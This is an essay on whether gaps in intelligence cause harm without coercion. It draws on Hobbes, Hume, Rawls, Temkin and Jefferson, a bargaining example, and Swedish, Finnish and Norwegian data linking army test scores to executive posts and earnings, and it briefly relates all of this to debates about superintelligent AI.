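# Does unequal intelligence cause harm by itself, or only when the powerful can coerce the weak?

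## The question and the terms it needs

More intelligent agents often have more power too, so when a less intelligent agent is harmed in dealing with them, it is hard to tell whether the difference in intelligence or the difference in power caused the harm. One answer is that unequal intelligence is harmless unless the more intelligent side can force or threaten the other. Another is that it can cause harm without force or threats, because people who understand less make mistakes, fall for tricks, lose customers to more intelligent competitors and come to depend on other people's judgement.

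Philosophers have long argued about whether unequal intelligence is harmful in itself, mainly with gifted and less gifted people in mind, and recent disputes about artificial intelligence have revived the question. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), traces the race to build it to the idea that "intelligence = power". If that is right, a more intelligent machine is also a more powerful one, and there is little left to settle. The question is harder if intelligence and power are separate. Perhaps people could then live safely beside much cleverer machines as long as they denied the machines force, money and positions of authority, or perhaps cleverness can hurt people without any of those things.

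### Intelligence and power

Intelligence here means the ability to learn, reason and solve problems, regardless of what an agent is permitted or equipped to do. A nurse who works out the diagnosis before the doctor shows intelligence, even if only doctors may sign prescriptions. An intelligence gap is a difference in intelligence between two agents or groups that deal with each other. Power is the ability to get what one wants even when others resist, whether through force, money, office or followers. A doctor who can overrule the nurse has power, even when the doctor is wrong.

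This sense of "intelligence" is close to that of mainstream psychology. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, quote a statement signed by 52 experts that lists reasoning, planning, solving problems, abstract thought and learning from experience. Legg and Hutter, who are AI researchers, prefer a more general definition. According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), they examined more than 70 definitions and settled on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They say explicitly that this definition treats intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning, whatever those capacities turn out to be. The psychologist Robert Sternberg, whom they also quote, similarly defines "successful intelligence" as a person's skill at getting whatever that person wants out of life.

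The one-sentence definition is useful for comparing people with animals or machines, since nobody has to decide in advance which mental skills count. But it doesn't work for the question of harm, because it makes intelligence a form of power. Almost every environment a person meets contains other people with other wishes, so whoever reliably achieves goals across many environments can get what they want even when others resist, which is almost exactly how power is defined. A six-year-old king with a loyal army gets his way in more situations than a penniless mathematician does, so by this definition he is the more intelligent of the two. If he were deposed, he would become far less intelligent, although nothing in his head had changed. And if every gap in intelligence is already a gap in power, nobody can ask what an intelligence gap does when power is absent.

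The mathematical version of Legg and Hutter's idea avoids the problem. It defines an agent as a rule that takes the history of observations and rewards so far and returns the next action. Everything else is part of the environment, and every agent chooses from the same finite list of actions. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins after a correct guess. A good player notices after some rounds that the coins are biased and changes the guess. Being a king gives no advantage in a test of this kind, because the army is part of the environment and the mathematician would also be tested in the king's position. The problem arises when someone applies the one-sentence version to people or machines in the positions they happen to occupy.

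The meaning of "power" can also shift. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, counts resources, information and improvements to an agent's own thinking as ways of increasing its power to achieve its goals, and quotes the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's remark that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". In that broad sense, a hiker who learns to read a map gains power, though not over anyone else. The question here concerns power over people who resist.

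An argument can fail if "intelligence" changes meaning between its premises. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, discusses an objection of this kind by the philosophers Müller and Cannon to the standard argument that superintelligent AI threatens human existence. They say that one premise is about general intelligence, while another, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals, is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to reason in the service of whatever goal one has. If they are right, the conclusion does not follow unless one of the premises is revised.

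Intelligence can lead to power, even though the two are defined separately. A clerk who understands the accounts better than anyone else may end up running the firm. Conversion is the use of intelligence to gain power that one did not have at the start. Defining the two terms separately lets us find out how often conversion happens.

### Coercion and its neighbours

Coercion is getting someone to comply by force, or by threatening to make them worse off if they refuse. A landlord coerces a tenant by threatening to change the locks unless the tenant pays an extra hundred. In *Coercion*, an encyclopedia article on the philosophical debate, Kiener distinguishes physical coercion, such as imprisonment, from volitional coercion, which usually works through threats.

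Most of the argument is about how to tell a threat from an offer. To threaten someone is to propose making them worse off if they refuse, while to make an offer is to propose making them better off if they accept. The distinction therefore depends on the baseline, the situation against which better and worse are measured. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article remains the starting point, distinguished what would normally happen from what morality requires. He imagined an owner who beats his slave every morning and promises to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer if the baseline is the usual beating, but a threat if the baseline is how people ought to be treated.

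Ordinary hard bargaining is not coercion. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* describes a buyer who badly wants a first edition of Mill's *On Liberty* and an owner who sets a very high price. The owner is in some sense demanding money and threatening to withhold the book, but a buyer who walks away is no worse off than before.

Some philosophers define coercion more broadly. Joel Feinberg held that even an offer is coercive when it leaves a person no acceptable alternative. His example is a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother has sex with him. *Coercive Wage Offers* connects the same dispute to the relation between employers and workers. The broader definition may well be right for deciding whether someone's consent was valid, but it would make the view that only coercion harms very easy to defend. Whenever a cleverer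 party hurt somebody without a threat, a defender could relabel the episode as coercion, which the narrow definition does not allow.

Several relations resemble coercion but differ from it. Domination is being subject to someone who could interfere with you at will, even if they never do. A shop assistant is dominated if her employer can dismiss her at any time without giving a reason, however kind he is. Manipulation is steering someone's choice by exploiting their errors or weaknesses, without a threat, as a gym does when it lets people join with one click but makes them cancel by letter. Exploitation is taking unfair advantage of someone, and it can happen even in a deal that benefits both sides, as when the only tow truck on a snowbound road charges ten times the usual fee and the stranded driver is still glad to pay. Displacement is losing one's living, land or influence to a more capable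 competitor who has made no threat, as when a grocer closes because a better-run shop has opened across the street.

Harm is ending up worse off than one would otherwise have been. A couple who buy a damp house on a surveyor's bad advice are harmed because good advice would have left them better off. But the definition is unclear unless the alternative is specified. A stranded driver who is charged a high fee for a tow is better off than with no tow truck, but worse off than with one that charges the normal fee. Whether the high fee harmed the driver depends on which comparison is used.

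### Natural and political inequality

The distinction between being cleverer and being in charge is much older than the dispute about machines. Rousseau's *Discourse on the Origin of Inequality Among Men* (1755) divides inequality into two kinds. Natural or physical inequality covers differences of age, health, bodily strength and the qualities of the mind. Moral or political inequality covers privileges that depend on convention, such as being richer, more honoured, more powerful, or able to exact obedience. Rousseau says some people enjoy these privileges "to the prejudice of others", so harm to others is part of how he defines political inequality, but not natural inequality.

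He then declines to ask whether the two inequalities are essentially connected. That would amount to asking whether those who command are better than those who obey, a question fit for slaves to discuss "in the hearing of their masters". The refusal, though easy to admire as politics, deals only with whether power goes to people who deserve it. Quick-witted people might still use their wits to gain power, deserved or not, or hurt slower people without gaining any.

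Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, makes a similar distinction for a different purpose. He writes that the natural distribution of talents is "neither just nor unjust", and that the same is true of the position into which a person is born. Only the way institutions deal with these natural facts can be just or unjust. He considers caste societies unjust because they use accidents of birth to assign people to closed classes. He proposes treating the distribution of talents as in some respects a common asset, so that gifted people may gain from their good fortune only on terms that also improve the situation of those who have lost out. He does not want to eliminate differences in talent, since he thinks policies that reduce the talents of others do not in general help the less fortunate.

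Rawls writes about injustice, and his test of a just society is stricter than a ban on threats. An economy without threats could still fail the test if the gifted pulled steadily ahead and everyone else gained nothing from their success. His theory therefore doesn't support the view that only coercion does harm. Like Rousseau, though, he thinks a difference in talent is not in itself grounds for complaint.

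Some egalitarians seem to disagree. Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, holds that it is unfair, and therefore bad, for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. Nobody chooses how intelligent to be, so an intelligence gap would seem to be bad in itself, even before anyone uses it.

Temkin's principle is about how well people's lives go, so he does not object to inequalities of height or hair colour in themselves. The principle applies to unequal intelligence only if we add either that less intelligent people lead worse lives as a result, or that having less intelligence is itself a way of being worse off. The first claim is partly a matter of fact, and the facts will vary from one society to another. The second is a claim about what makes a life good, and many people would reject it.

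Any view that treats inequality as bad in itself also faces a well-known objection. If half the people in a world were blind, blinding the rest would make that world more equal. Critics find it abominable to suggest that this would improve matters in even one respect. Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, accepts the suggestion and denies that it is abominable. He argues that universal blindness would be fairer but far worse overall, so nobody should blind anyone. By the same reasoning, a drug that dulled every mind to the level of the dullest would have one good effect among many bad ones.

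Temkin argues that the objection draws its force from a principle he calls the Slogan: one situation cannot be worse than another if there is no one for whom it is worse. He appeals to desert to challenge this principle. He thinks a world in which the wicked live better than saints is worse than one in which they get what they deserve, even if no one in it is worse off. This is a good counterexample, and it weakens the objection considerably. But it doesn't show that unequal intelligence does *harm*, because harm requires someone who ends up worse off than they would otherwise have been. Unequal intelligence may be bad even when it leaves no one worse off, but in that case it isn't harmful.

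### Three claims about unequal intelligence

Someone who says that unequal intelligence is bad for the less intelligent could therefore mean any of these:

- An intelligence gap is bad in itself, even if nobody ends up worse off because of it.
- An intelligence gap can do harm without coercion, through error, manipulation, displacement or dependence. This is the gap view.
- An intelligence gap does harm only when the more intelligent side can coerce the other. This is the coercion-only view.

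The claim that the gap is bad in itself depends on arguments about value, such as Temkin's, and no record of who lost what could refute it. The gap view and the coercion-only view are claims about causes, and they contradict each other, so cases can test them. One clear case of harm caused by a gap between parties who cannot coerce each other would refute the coercion-only view as a universal rule. Its defenders could still say that such harms are small or rare compared with coerced ones, so the size of the losses matters too. Cases in which power differs but reasoning ability need not, such as David Hume's imagined creatures who are rational but too weak to resist, help show what power does on its own.

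Some evidence suggests that disputes about AI are more about causes than values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used a set of language models to analyse the arguments that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast made about AI. They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions on existential risk, paired optimistic with pessimistic ones, and looked for the premises on which each pair disagreed. They then excluded disagreements that would disappear if another were resolved. Of the rest, about 40 per cent concerned what causes what, 26 per cent concerned forecasts, and only 11 per cent concerned what is desirable. Guests on one podcast don't represent people in general, and speakers often leave their values unstated, although the method tries to recover unstated premises. Still, the result suggests that evidence is relevant to much of the disagreement.

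### One bicycle, five outcomes

A small sale shows how the views differ. A bicycle is worth 40 to its owner and 80 to a buyer. Any price between those figures leaves both better off, with a total gain of 40 to share. If they bargain with equal skill, they settle on 60 and each gains 20.

A cleverer buyer hides any eagerness, notices that the seller is in a hurry, and gets the bicycle for 48. The seller gains 8 and the buyer gains 32.

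The buyer might instead mislead the seller about the bicycle's value with an expert-sounding story about metal fatigue in old frames. If the seller then sells it for 30 when keeping it was worth 40, the seller loses 10.

Suppose instead that the buyer can threaten to do damage worth 30. A seller who refuses keeps a bicycle worth 40 but loses 30, which leaves 10, so any price above 10 is better than refusing. If they settle on 20, the seller loses 20 on a bicycle worth 40.

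Finally, suppose a cleverer rival with a similar bicycle reaches the customer first. The seller keeps the bicycle and loses the expected gain of 20, though nobody has threatened anyone.

| What happens | Price | Seller's result compared with keeping the bicycle | Seller's result compared with the equal-skill sale at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal skill | 60 | +20 | 0 |
| Cleverer buyer | 48 | +8 | −12 |
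| Misled seller | 30 | −10 | −30 |
| Buyer who threatens | 20 | −20 | −40 |
| Cleverer rival | no sale | 0 | −20 |

The sale at 48 fits the coercion-only view. There was a gap but no threat, and the seller ended up with more than before. To find harm in it, a defender of the gap view has to compare it with the sale at 60 and count the missing 12. That comparison seems natural if the question is what the *gap* caused, because it imagines the same sale without the gap. But the seller never had a claim to 60, and many people would call the result a poor bargain and nothing worse. Some would call it exploitation, which would make the sale unfair even though the seller did better than with no deal.

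The sale at 30 counts against the coercion-only view, because the seller loses on either comparison and no threat occurs. Defenders of that view can reply that a lie caused the loss, and that a less intelligent buyer could have told it convincingly. This reply has some force, since inside knowledge or plain dishonesty is often enough to fool someone without a gap in intelligence. But it concedes that people can lose without being coerced. The seller would also lose the same 10 without any lie if they misjudged what the bicycle was worth and a sharper buyer noticed the mistake and kept quiet. This one example doesn't show how often gaps in intelligence produce such mistakes, or how large the resulting losses are.

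The threat produces the worst result in the table, and intelligence plays no part in it. A much less intelligent buyer with the same large friend would have got the same price. This is the strongest support for the coercion-only view, because it shows that power can do harm without superior intelligence. But the view also requires that superior intelligence be harmless without power, and the example doesn't show that. If the buyer had no large friend at first and used superior intelligence to recruit one, the loss would come through coercion but start with the intelligence gap. This is conversion, and both sides can cite it as support.

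The lost customer is the hardest case to classify. The seller is no worse off than if they had kept the bicycle, and the customer may well have got a better deal from the rival, but the seller is 20 worse off than if the sale they had reason to expect had gone through. This case supports the gap view only if losing an expected gain counts as harm, and most people would say it doesn't for one second-hand bicycle. Their answer may change if the seller makes a living from selling bicycles and the rival wins every customer from then on, because the seller would then have no income, despite still having every bicycle and valuing each at 40.

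## Hume's case: rational creatures too weak to resist

Even the bicycle seller who was threatened could have called the police or come back with friends. The Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures too weak to resist at all, and asked what humans would owe them. He was reworking an argument that the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes had published a century earlier in *Leviathan* (1651).

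### Hobbes on natural equality

In the chapter *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, Hobbes admits that some people are stronger or quicker than others. He thinks the differences are too small to entitle anyone to a benefit that others couldn't claim as well. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or joining forces with others in the same danger.

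Hobbes thinks minds are even more equal than bodies. He argues that prudence is only experience and that everyone gains experience at about the same rate. He also jokes that nature must have shared out wisdom fairly, since everyone is content with their own share. Neither point proves much. People who understand little may be content because they don't notice what they are missing, and Hobbes reaches his conclusion only after setting aside science and skill with words, in which people differ a great deal. But his argument about killing doesn't require equal minds, only that nobody is clever enough to be safe from everyone else.

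Because people are roughly equal in ability, they have equal hopes of getting what they want, and two people who want the same thing become enemies. Each has reason to strike first, and without a common power to keep order, the result is a war of everyone against everyone. People want peace because they fear death and want a comfortable life, and they can use reason to find terms on which they could agree. They accept common rules because any person might kill any other.

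In a later chapter, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, Hobbes disputes Aristotle's view that nature makes wiser people fit to command and others fit to serve. He replies that hardly anyone is so foolish as to prefer being governed by others, and that people who think themselves wise rarely win when they fight. He adds that even if nature did make people unequal, those who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms, so everyone must treat everyone else as an equal.

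That argument gives people of modest intelligence considerable protection, but only if their refusal to make peace would leave the other side worse off. Hobbes recognized this in *Of the Kingdome of God by Nature*, where he writes that a man of irresistible power would have had no reason not to rule everyone else at his own discretion. He uses the point to explain God's right to rule, since he thinks no human being has such power.

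### The thought experiment

Hume considers beings over whom humans do have such power. Hume, in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), sets out to show that the rules of justice exist only because they are useful to society. If nature supplied everything in unlimited plenty, he argues, nobody would bother with property. After a shipwreck, on the other hand, people may grab whatever will save them, whoever owned it before. He then varies the people instead of the supplies, and the argument runs roughly like this:

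1. A species of rational creatures lives among human beings. They are so inferior in strength "both of body and mind" that they cannot resist, and however badly we provoke them, they cannot make us feel their resentment.
2. Rules of justice bind people only where the rules are useful.
3. Taking things from these creatures never causes us any inconvenience, so rules against it would be useless.
4. We therefore owe the creatures no justice, and they can have no property that we are bound to respect.

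Hume thinks the "laws of humanity" still oblige us to treat the creatures gently. But they must hand over whatever we want, they keep their possessions only by our permission, and nothing restrains us except our compassion and kindness. This is domination even if every human is kind, because a creature who has lived in the same hut for forty years can keep it only as long as no human wants it.

Hume is writing about what people owe the creatures, and he makes no claim about how much the creatures would lose. The losses he does describe all come through people's power over them. To see whether the difference in intelligence contributes anything, we have to separate the creatures' weakness of mind from their weakness of body, which Hume puts together.

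Suppose first that the creatures have feeble bodies but minds as good as ours. They could plot and find allies, as Hobbes says weak people do, and make us feel their resentment by poisoning a few wells. So weak bodies alone would not make them helpless.

The creatures could instead have strong bodies and weak minds. Hume says that humans are "plainly" in this commanding position over animals, but *The Elements of a Humean Theory of Justice* (Cruise, 2020) points out that many animals are much stronger than people. An ox could kill the farmer who leads it to slaughter, but it doesn't know where it is going and can't arrange with the other oxen to refuse.

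Hume's conclusion therefore depends on whether the creatures can retaliate, and intelligence matters because it is one of the things that lets them do so. This partly supports the coercion-only view, since people would have to leave a slow-witted creature alone if it had a deadly sting. But a large enough gap in intelligence can also create a gap in power between parties who started with equal physical strength.

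Another difficulty is that Hume's rules of justice would not fully protect the creature with the sting. By his reasoning people would owe it justice, so they could not simply seize its hut. But his rules also let owners give up property by consent and require people to keep their promises. A quick-witted human could therefore persuade the creature to trade the hut for a handful of beads, a bargain it doesn't understand, without breaking any rule.

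Hume knew that clever people can profit without force. Later in the *Enquiry* he describes a "sensible knave", who generally keeps the rules but breaks them whenever he can get away with it. Cruise stresses that the knave must be clever enough to secure his long-term interests while he cheats. He can do this without being strong, as long as he is better at hiding his cheating than his neighbours are at detecting it. This counts in favour of the gap view, although the knave's dishonesty contributes as much to the harm as his intelligence does.

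### Compassion as the only protection

The real cases Hume mentions give little reason to expect gentle treatment. He writes that Europeans' "great superiority" over American Indians tempted them to imagine themselves in the same position towards the Indians as humans would be towards his imagined creatures, and that they threw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". Hume takes this superiority for granted, but the Indians could resist and often did, so they were never as helpless as those creatures. Europeans' belief that they were far enough above the Indians was enough to make them abandon both justice and the compassion that was supposed to remain without it.

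Hume gave a good explanation of why this happens in an essay of 1752, which Pomona College reproduces in class notes on Hobbes and Hume. He observes that people who grow up with unlimited authority over slaves usually show little humanity, and he says that slavery turned every man of rank in the ancient world into a petty tyrant. If he is right, unchecked power reduces the kindness that the weak creatures would have to rely on.

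Hume's other human example is women, whom he says men in many nations reduce to something like slavery and deny all property. He says men acting together have enough bodily force to maintain this, but women commonly break up the alliance through persuasion and charm, and so gain a share of the rights of society. This would be a case of conversion, but Hume's account was much too optimistic, because English law at the time still gave a husband control over most of his wife's property, regardless of how persuasive she was.

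The philosopher Annette Baier thinks Hume had women in mind all along. In *Hume on Resentment*, Baier (1980) notes that his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* did not make equality a condition of justice, but did have a chapter on the special duties of chastity that society imposes on women. The natural next question was whether women had any say in the conventions that imposed those duties. Baier's suggestion is plausible, though Hume discusses animals and Indians before women. If it is correct, the creatures' inferior minds may matter less than they seem to, because Hume himself held that the combined bodily force of men kept women down.

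### Equal power or mutual dependence?

Hume's readers disagree about what the creatures lack. David Gauthier reads Hume as a contractarian like himself, someone who thinks rules of justice are justified if each person would gain by agreeing to them. When Hume says that justice rests on public utility, Gauthier takes him to mean that each person can expect the rules to be useful to himself. On this reading, justice requires roughly equal power. Strong people would gain nothing by agreeing to leave the creatures' huts alone, so there is no such rule to break.

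Cruise objects that Gauthier ties duty too closely to personal advantage. On Gauthier's account, someone who would gain more by moving abroad would have a stronger duty to respect property there than at home, even if the rules at home were better overall. The objection to the theory is fair, but it doesn't settle what Hume meant.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart uses rough equality to explain why societies have law. People differ in strength and even more in intellect, he observes, but nobody is powerful enough to dominate the rest for long without help, since even the strongest person has to sleep. Everyone therefore has reason to accept a system of mutual restraint. Hart thinks international law works differently because states are so unequal, which makes a powerful state much harder to punish than a powerful person. He claims only that a legal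 system is easier to sustain when nobody can ignore the others, not that weak people deserve less.

Cruise proposes instead that the missing condition is mutual dependence. Hume usually shows that justice needs some condition by describing what happens at both extremes, as he does with plenty and scarcity, and with perfect kindness and total greed. Shortly after the weak creatures, he imagines people who can each survive and reproduce entirely alone, and says they would have no use for justice either. Cruise concludes that the creatures, who depend on us completely, and the solitary people, who depend on nobody, are the two ends of one scale, and that justice belongs in between, where people need each other. Hume had already stressed in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740) that a human being alone has great needs and little strength, and that only society makes up for this.

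The pattern is there in the text, but Cruise's reading fits poorly with Hume's description of the creatures. Cruise says that only the creatures could benefit from dealing with us. Hume says that they must give up whatever we covet, so they evidently have things we want, though they can't withhold them.

Suppose a farmer could seize 10 sacks of grain from a neighbour. If the neighbour would retaliate by burning a barn with 15 sacks in it, the farmer would end up 5 sacks worse off. If the neighbour can't retaliate, the farmer gains 10. Now suppose the neighbour can't retaliate but does harvest work worth 15 sacks to the farmer, and would stop working if the grain were seized. The farmer would again lose 5. But if the farmer can force the neighbour to keep working, the farmer gains 10. Slave owners could force people to work in this way, so although they depended heavily on the people they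 enslaved, that dependence gave those people very little protection.

So the reading based on power fits the passage about the creatures better, even if mutual dependence fits the section as a whole. The difference still matters for intelligence. Cruise argues that people can cooperate, in Hume's sense, only if they can communicate, coordinate their actions and hold each other to account. If some people fell so far behind that nobody gained anything by working with them, the mutual dependence reading would place them outside justice without anyone having threatened them, which is close to displacement. On the reading based on power, justice would still cover them as long as they remained dangerous.

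On Baier's reading, the equality that matters is the ability to make others feel the effects of one's resentment. Because the creatures are rational, they can obey orders, hand things over and resent having to do so, but they can't make the stronger party feel the effects of that resentment.

Thomas Reid, a philosopher and one of Hume's early critics, based an objection on the creatures' ability to resent what we do to them. To resent something is to feel wronged by someone, not merely hurt. If the creatures can feel this, they seem to grasp injustice already, before any useful rule exists. Cruise answers on Hume's behalf that many injuries make sense only under a convention, since nobody can steal where nobody owns anything, and that other injuries are wrong without being unjust. This answer works for theft, but it is much less convincing for a creature beaten for fun, whose complaint doesn't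 seem to depend on a convention at all.

### Jefferson on Newton

In a letter of February 1809, printed as *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Henri Grégoire*, Jefferson, then in his last days as US president, denied that intelligence gives anyone authority over others. Grégoire, a French bishop, had sent him a book about the literature of Black writers, partly in answer to doubts that Jefferson had published about the intelligence of Black people. Jefferson replied that he would be glad to see those doubts refuted, but that "whatever be their degree of talent it is no measure of their rights". He added that Isaac Newton had a better understanding than other people but was not therefore "Lord of the person or property of others".

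Jefferson himself held hundreds of people in slavery over his lifetime. He was also less open-minded than his letter to Grégoire suggests. Eight months later, in the *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Joel Barlow (October 8, 1809)*, he called that letter "a very soft answer" and dismissed Grégoire's evidence. He also wrote that Benjamin Banneker, a Black mathematician who made almanacs, had a mind "of very common stature indeed".

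None of this makes the principle false. A slaveholder can state a good argument against slavery, and this one is good because it doesn't depend on how the dispute about intelligence is resolved. Even if Grégoire's evidence had been worthless, the people Jefferson enslaved would have had the same claim to freedom.

Jefferson seems not to have kept to the principle even within the letter. In its closing lines, which appear in the fuller *Letter to Henri Gregoire*, he thanks the bishop for his examples of "respectable intelligence" among Black people and says that these examples are bound to hasten "the day of their relief". If talent is no measure of rights, it is odd that evidence of talent should bring relief closer. His prediction may still have been sound, because people who believe that others are unintelligent are often readier to tolerate their mistreatment, whether or not they think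 it justified.

The Newton example is also easier than Hume's case. Newton was one man among neighbours who could have resisted him, so Hume and Hobbes would both have agreed that his genius gave him no right to their property. Jefferson would disagree with them only if he said the same about a Newton whom nobody could resist. He makes no exception for helpless people, so his words allow for that, and on his view Hume's creatures would own their huts.

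### When the balance fails

In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects to theories that say we owe justice only to those who can match us in power or repay us with benefits, because they leave out the people who most need it. People with severe disabilities may have no claim to justice under these theories, and neither may animals. Cruise quotes a more lurid objection from the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who worries that such a theory would let people use those who contribute nothing for testing bullets, or bronze them as statues.

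Cruise replies that Hume would condemn all this as cruelty, and that duties of humanity can be very strict even though they are not duties of justice. This explains what is wrong with the bullets but not with taking the hut, because a kind master who gently moved a creature out and found it somewhere warm to sleep would have done nothing wrong by Hume's standard. The creature could ask for mercy, but it could not claim its home as a right. Contractarians may be able to do better. Cohen (2016) argues in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism* that their approach can give human beings equal standing in some respects and can require decent treatment for many animals, and that Gauthier sometimes made it look narrower than it is.

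If rights do rest on power, an intelligence gap is fairly safe only while people remain roughly equal in power. Clever people are then still vulnerable when they sleep, and their neighbours can combine against them. But plotting and forming alliances, which Hobbes thinks make the weak dangerous, both take intelligence. A group that could see through every plot and persuade every ally to change sides would have much less to fear. Its members would also lose their reason to keep the common rules, even if they were no greedier than before.

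If rights do not rest on power, as Jefferson and Nussbaum hold, no gap in intelligence gives anyone permission to take anything. This view is more attractive, but it doesn't protect anyone by itself. The enslaved people at Monticello, Jefferson's estate, had the rights he described in his letter, but Virginia law enforced his ownership of them.

Baier gives a more hopeful example. Children don't make the laws and couldn't defeat adults in a fight, but adults can still agree on laws that give children rights. Weak people can therefore have enforceable rights if someone powerful is willing to act for them. Hobbes thought everyone needed something similar, because agreements were worth little until there was a power strong enough to make all sides keep them.

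For Hume's creatures, that power could only come from human beings, who would have to restrain other humans without gaining anything by it. They would also have to be clever enough to recognize an unfair bargain. A magistrate with no more understanding than the creatures could stop a man from seizing a creature's hut, but might well approve a contract in which the creature traded the hut for beads.

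## Human differences in ability: Swedish records and a laboratory game

Hume's creatures are imaginary, but real people also differ in intelligence. If an intelligence gap were dangerous by itself, some of the danger should be visible among them. The best records come from the Nordic countries, whose armies tested nearly every young man and whose registers later recorded what he earned.

### The argument from human inequality

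Some people argue that AI would overpower humanity simply by being more intelligent. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that intelligence doesn't seem to work like that among people ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival). Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. People differ widely in intelligence.
2. The most intelligent people neither rule the rest nor destroy them.
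3. If an intelligence gap were enough to bring catastrophe on the less intelligent, the most intelligent people would have done one or the other by now.
4. So an intelligence gap alone does not bring catastrophe.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but Grace's evidence for the second premise is informal. By her very rough figures, someone with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98 per cent of people, earns between $6,000 and $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. That extra income wouldn't give anyone control over their neighbours. She adds that Mensa, a society for people with very high test scores, is not a major force in the world, and that elected representatives are only somewhat more intelligent than average.

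### Swedish chief executives

Chief executives are a reasonable sample of people with power, because they can close a factory over the objections of everyone who works in it. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?* (2018), followed 1.3 million Swedish men born between 1951 and 1978, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. Military service was compulsory, so nearly all the men had taken two days of army tests at 18. Four tests measured cognitive ability: reasoning, vocabulary, spatial puzzles and technical understanding. A psychologist also interviewed each man and scored him on traits such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility, and the army recorded his height.

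The median chief executive of a large company (assets of at least 10 billion kronor, about $1.3 billion) had scored higher than 83 per cent of men in cognitive ability and 92 per cent in the interview, and he was taller than 74 per cent. Adams and colleagues combined the three traits, weighting each by how well it predicted becoming a chief executive, and on this measure he ranked above 95 per cent of men. The interview score had the largest weight, and a centimetre of height counted about as much as 0.9 of an IQ point.

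These are good scores, but about 17 per cent of men, or some 220,000 in a sample of this size, were more intelligent than the median large-company chief executive, and more than 60,000 had a better combination of traits. About 18,000 of these 60,000 were managers, and 3,610 of those ran smaller companies, about 25 for every large-company chief executive. Perhaps most of the others wanted to be surgeons or professors, but it is hard to believe that so many managers had no interest in promotion.

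Pay was even less closely related to ability. Chief executives of large companies earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and still 9.7 times as much after Adams and colleagues adjusted for the three traits. On the logarithmic scale economists use to compare pay, the traits explain about a tenth of this premium, and roughly a quarter of the much smaller premium for doctors, lawyers and engineers.

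A man could also come to run a company because he or his family owned it. Founders and heirs who ran family firms scored about half a standard deviation lower in cognitive ability than the chief executives of other companies, or 7 to 8 points on an IQ scale. Some of them may have had other strengths, such as connections or an early start in business, and some heirs may have got the job simply because of who their parents were.

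Even so, about 17 per cent of large-company chiefs came from the top 4 per cent in cognitive ability, so men in that group were roughly four times as likely as the average man to reach such a post. Intelligence seems to have helped them gain power, but only modestly, since nearly all of the top 4 per cent never became chiefs. The army also reported scores in only nine bands, and the highest band grouped very bright conscripts with the most brilliant man of their generation. If only the most brilliant few can turn intelligence into great power, we could not tell from these data.

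### Do the highest earners score highest?

Another set of Swedish records suggests that, among well-paid men, higher pay no longer goes with higher intelligence. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, matched army test scores with the wages of 59,000 men. Over most of the wage range, better-paid men had clearly higher scores. But above about 60,000 euros a year, average ability levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115, which about 16 men in 100 exceed. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them, although Linköping University (2023), where Keuschnigg works, reports that they earned twice as much as the next 2 per cent. A summary from the University of Amsterdam (2023) suggests that luck and social background probably play a large part at that level.

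Marko Terviö's *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023) makes the same comparison for Finland, using men's army test scores and their average earnings between the ages of 35 and 45. The Finnish and Swedish curves look very similar below the top tenth of earners, but the Finnish curve gets steeper near the top. Men at the 80th percentile of earnings had an average score at about the 60th percentile of the test, men at the 90th were at about the 68th, and the top 1 per cent of earners were at the 80th. Of that top 1 per cent, 29 per cent had scored in the highest of the nine bands. In Sweden the corresponding share falls steeply among the top few per cent of earners.

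Terviö considers several explanations:

- The two countries may draw the line between wages and capital income differently, which matters most for rich men who own companies. But leaving business income out of the Finnish figures made little difference.
- Swedes took the test before their service began and Finns in its early weeks. If many future top earners in Sweden didn't bother to try, their scores would be too low. The coverage of the tests differs too, at 94 per cent of native-born men in Sweden and 80 per cent in Finland, though more than 85 per cent of Finland's top earners had taken it.
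- The Finnish register replaces the very highest wages with a single typical figure. This could blur the relation near the top, but it should make the Finnish curve flatter, which is the opposite of what Terviö found.

He calls the difference a mystery. He later worked with two colleagues to add Norway. *Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024) reports the same steepening in both Finland and Norway, with more than 350,000 men in each. The Swedish plateau now looks like the exception, because the steepening appears in two countries and in much larger samples.

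This disagreement matters less than it seems for the argument from human inequality, because the researchers broadly agree on how intelligent top earners are, even though they disagree about whether intelligence keeps rising with earnings at the very top. In Finland and Norway, the top 1 per cent of earners scored on average one standard deviation above men with median earnings, and the Swedish plateau is at about the same height. Among 100 men chosen at random in any of these countries, the typical top earner would rank roughly sixteenth in intelligence.

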